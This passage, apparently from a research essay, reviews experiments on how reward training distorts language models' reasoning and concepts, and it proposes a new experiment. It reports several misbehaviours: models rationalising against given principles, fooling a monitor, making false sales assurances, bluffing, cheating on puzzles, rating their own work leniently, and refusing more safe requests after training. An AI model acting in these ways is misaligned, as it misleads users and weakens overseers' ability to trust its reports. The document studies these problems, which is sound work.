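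In each of ten training rounds, the model made 16 attempts at every question and learned from those with the highest and lowest scores. Howe and Carroll tested it with written principles that opposed what it had learned. A model trained to recommend immediate payoffs, for example, was given principles favouring long-term benefit. As training went on, the models in all five settings followed the principles less and increasingly distorted them in their reasoning to fit the rewarded answer. One model recommended an immediate payoff over a larger delayed one because "I may not even need it in a year". Another justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would make people angry and so lead to change.

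To measure this, Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Their graphs show the average rating rising over the ten rounds in every setting. As a check, one of them also rated 50 examples from the eighth round of one setting. The two sets of ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46, but were at opposite ends of the scale in one. That is good agreement on a subjective question, but the only human rater was an author, and the check covered only one setting.

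The four advice settings form two opposed pairs, which makes it easier to tell what caused the change. Models that started out identical and trained on the same questions ended up arguing for opposite recommendations, depending on which one had been rewarded. Assigning the reward this way is much like drawing lots to decide who plays the plaintiff in the injury claim. Nothing else about the training differed, so the direction of the reasoning must have come from the reward.

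The set-up may exaggerate the effect, though. In the advice settings, the prompt asked the model for its own view of the right answer before it worked through the principles, which could lead it to spend the rest of its reasoning defending that view. With a stricter prompt, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly. Howe and Carroll also ran each experiment only once. They found that the models' justifications sometimes led a small monitoring model to classify an answer as obeying the principles when it didn't.

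All of this evidence comes from what the models wrote, so it can't show that an internal concept changed. A model could still accurately represent what the principles require but have learned to write excuses for ignoring them. It would help to know whether the trained models could still judge answers they didn't write by the same principles.

Written reasoning can also leave out what drives an answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three open models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured option A. Sometimes a model switched to the hinted option without mentioning the hint. A probe applied to the model's internal activity before it wrote anything predicted these switches about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, detected them from the complete reasoning. A probe applied after the reasoning did better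 than GPT-5 nano. Hints rather than reward caused these switches, but the results are a good reason to examine a model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning.

### What a trained model still knows

Reward can change a model's claims without making it much worse at distinguishing true from false. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tested a shopping assistant built on Llama 3 8B before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. They controlled what information the assistant had about a feature the customer wanted, such as whether a phone supported 5G. The table gives the percentage of answers that claimed the product had the feature.

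| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |

False assurances increased most when the assistant had no information, much as Engelmann's participants showed more wishful thinking about patterns that were hard to read.

Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question. After training, it made many more positive claims even where its estimated belief in them was low. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. The equivalent in Ruth's case would be misreporting, which doesn't threaten the entanglement reply.

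That conclusion may be right, but the probability that the model chooses a quiz option is still a measure of its output. The quiz may also be a neutral case, because customer satisfaction depended on the sales talk and not on quiz answers. A model could judge the phone correctly in a quiz but misjudge it while selling, and this method wouldn't detect that local distortion.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of two open models with that of the assistants developers had made from them by further training. For each model, they recorded activity on simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in, and subtracted the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones. The result is a direction in the model's activity that represents truth. This direction was very similar before and after the further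 training, and the original model's direction still worked when the researchers used it to influence the assistant's judgments. The direction for refusing harmful requests changed considerably more, and the original model's version worked poorly in the assistant.

But the training gave these models no reason to get the locations of cities wrong. The entanglement reply and the theory that reward distorts concepts locally both predict that the models' representation of truth will survive in such cases, so the result doesn't help to decide between them. The change in the refusal direction may be a hint that training has the most effect on what it targets. However, refusal is a behavior, and it can change while the model's idea of harm stays the same.

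Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles are a harder test, because training there did reward false verdicts. Their old probe could still rank the statements in the models that had learned to bluff, but its cutoff was wrong. The new probes they fitted to these models were 97.5–98.8% accurate at identifying whether a statement logically followed, compared with 99% in the original model.

One model that had only partly turned to bluffing answered truthfully on 35% of the statements that didn't follow, but the old probe, with its old cutoff, classified 87% of all the statements correctly. About half of the statements followed, so the probe must have been right on at least 74% of the rest. It therefore can't have been reading only the answer the model was about to give.

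A new probe can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to reach a verdict, because researchers give the probe the right labels and it finds whatever pattern matches them. An old probe can also fail while the model still represents the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), researchers fitted a probe on a number-comparison task in which the rule was always "greater". The probe was perfect until the rule flipped, and then in some layers of the network it got every case backwards, because it was tracking the sizes of the numbers instead of whether the answer was right. A new probe in the later layers was perfect under the flipped rule, so the model still represented the truth.

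### Rewards read from internal activity

The experiments closest to the original proposal, rewarding a system by its own concept, come from Goodfire, a company that builds tools for reading and changing models' internal activity. One of these was Prasad and colleagues' system, which cut false claims by 58%. Placing corrections inside the answer accounted for 35 of those 58 percentage points. Prasad and colleagues report that the original model achieved about 25 of the 35 without any reward training, because the system had it insert corrections as it wrote.

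Training lasted about 360 steps and did little measurable harm. The model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 on average, against 63.6), so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less. On nine of ten standard tests, its score changed by no more than one point. On the tenth, a broad knowledge test called MMLU, it fell from 69.2 to 67.2. That drop could be chance, but any damage to the model's grasp of facts should show up on a knowledge test.

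Prasad and colleagues then checked whether the reward probes, which they had built on the original model, still worked on the trained one. The trained model wrote 32 possible corrections for each false claim, and the probes picked the best, using either the original model's activity or the trained model's. An outside grader with web search found that the chosen corrections succeeded about equally often in both cases.

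This is encouraging, but it doesn't test what happens when reward acts on a model's own concept. The reward came from a frozen copy, so a change in the trained model's internal verdict did not by itself increase the reward.

Choosing the best of 32 corrections also tests only how the probes rank them. If training had raised the score of every correction by the same amount, the probes would have picked the same ones. A test like this would have missed most of what went wrong with Bottman and Oblomkov's old probe. Prasad and colleagues call their result "only a first data point". It covers one concept in one model, from a single training run, and comes from the company that develops the method.

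In the other Goodfire experiment, Fel and colleagues measured a concept before and after training, but mostly on neutral cases. They rewarded two small models for answers that a frozen copy scored as harmless, then applied the original harmfulness probe to 1,000 existing answers from a public collection. The probe scored a harmful answer above a safe one 84–85% of the time, down from 87% before training, even though the direction representing harm had rotated by about 50 degrees in one of the models. The concept seems to have survived for those answers. But the models were rewarded for answers they wrote themselves, and the result could have been the same if they had become lenient only about their own answers.

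### Leniency towards their own work

Language models are lenient about their own answers, whether or not reward is the cause. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate how correct or risky various actions were, such as changes to a program or emails that might leak confidential documents. The same action appeared either in a message from the user or in the model's own turn. Each model rated actions more favourably in its own turn in at least some of the tests.

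The programs give the clearest evidence, because automatic tests can show which changes work. When a change came from the user, the model rated a working change above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated its own change in the same turn it wrote it, and to 92% when it did so in the next turn. Ratings rose most for broken changes. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code in which they had followed a planted instruction to do something unsafe. Giving one model more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

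Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias. The bias was strongest when the code appeared in the model's own turn and the model had actually written it. For the programs, code by another model usually got much less extra credit in the same position. So models seem to recognize their own work without being trained to, partly from its place in the conversation and partly from the text itself. If reward applied only to a model's own answers, the penalty for distinguishing them from other answers (g in the cost model) would probably be small.

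This is the closest match to Ruth in AI research. The model judges code accurately when somebody else offers it, but less accurately when the same code is its own. The comparison therefore shows that the model is competent in the neutral case, which the injury-claim experiments did not show.

However, the models had nothing to gain from a favourable rating, and Khullar and colleagues didn't train them. Learning to predict human writing could be enough to produce the bias, since people who have just proposed a solution usually defend it. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an action commits the model to it, which biases its later judgment. Testing the same model before and after reward training would show whether reward adds to the bias. Their experiment also measured only ratings, so it doesn't show whether the bias extends to the model's internal concept.

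### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measures the same concept on both rewarded and neutral cases, before and after training, while also tracking general ability. An experiment that did could use the concept of whether the cited documents support an answer. Researchers can check whether they do, and summarising texts, answering questions and choosing between sources all require the concept.

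The researchers would collect answers written by the model, some supported and some not. They would show the model each answer twice, once in its own turn, where training would reward a high score for support, and once in a user's message, where it wouldn't. Before training, they would fit a probe on answers on many subjects by many writers, so that the probe couldn't rely on a shortcut.

Let R be the average score that the probe gives to unsupported answers in the model's own turn, and N its average score for the same answers from a user. With 0 for before training and 1 for after,

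local distortion = (R₁ − R₀) − (N₁ − N₀)

As an invented example, suppose training raises R from 0.25 to 0.55 and N from 0.10 to 0.15. The local distortion is then 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Researchers who measured only after training would find a gap of 0.40 and attribute all of it to reward, although the model was already 0.15 more lenient towards its own answers before training.

Copies of the same model would then be trained in different ways. One would earn reward from a readout of its own current activity, another from a frozen copy, and a third from an outside fact-checker. A fourth would get random rewards with the same average, like Bottman and Oblomkov's lottery, to show what training does by itself. Each kind of training would run with and without ordinary tasks that use the concept, and with and without regular checks on the rewarded answers. The cost model predicts that ordinary tasks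 will prevent a general distortion, but that only the checks will prevent a local one.

The researchers should test the particular abilities that depend on judging support as well as overall ability, because a model can get worse at one task while its overall score barely changes. One of the models that Fel and colleagues trained to avoid harmful answers kept 98% of its original usefulness score, but the share of safe requests it answered in a test of excessive refusal fell from 98% to 80%. The researchers should also include neutral cases that resemble the rewarded ones, because effects can spread to similar tasks. When Fel and colleagues rewarded a model for solving number puzzles without penalising cheating, its rate of cheating on chess puzzles also rose from 30% to 99%, though it had never trained on chess.

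The table shows how to read the main possible results.

| Probe's scores for answers from a user | Probe's scores for the model's own answers | Abilities that use the concept | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Too high | Intact | Local distortion, or decoupling only in rewarded cases |
| Too high | Too high | Worse | Wide damage, as the entanglement reply predicts |
| Too high | Too high | Intact | Decoupling |
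| Accurate | Accurate, but the model's written verdicts are too favourable | Intact | Misreporting |

If only the scores for the model's own answers are too high, the researchers would still need to determine whether the model misjudges those answers or the probe misreads the model. They could ask the model to predict what an outside fact-checker would find, without rewarding the prediction in training. If the model correctly predicts that its answer will fail, it still represents the answer as unsupported, and the probe's readout has probably decoupled from that representation. If it wrongly predicts that the answer will pass, the error goes beyond the readout. The same test would be less conclusive for fairness, because Stark and Milyavsky's law students predicted the judge's decision without favoring their own side and still called a self-serving sum fair.

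A well-funded research group could afford this experiment. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for their first 300 training steps. The group could also stop the reward at the end, continue training on ordinary tasks alone, and measure the concept again. If ordinary tasks protect a model's concepts, the distortion should fade.
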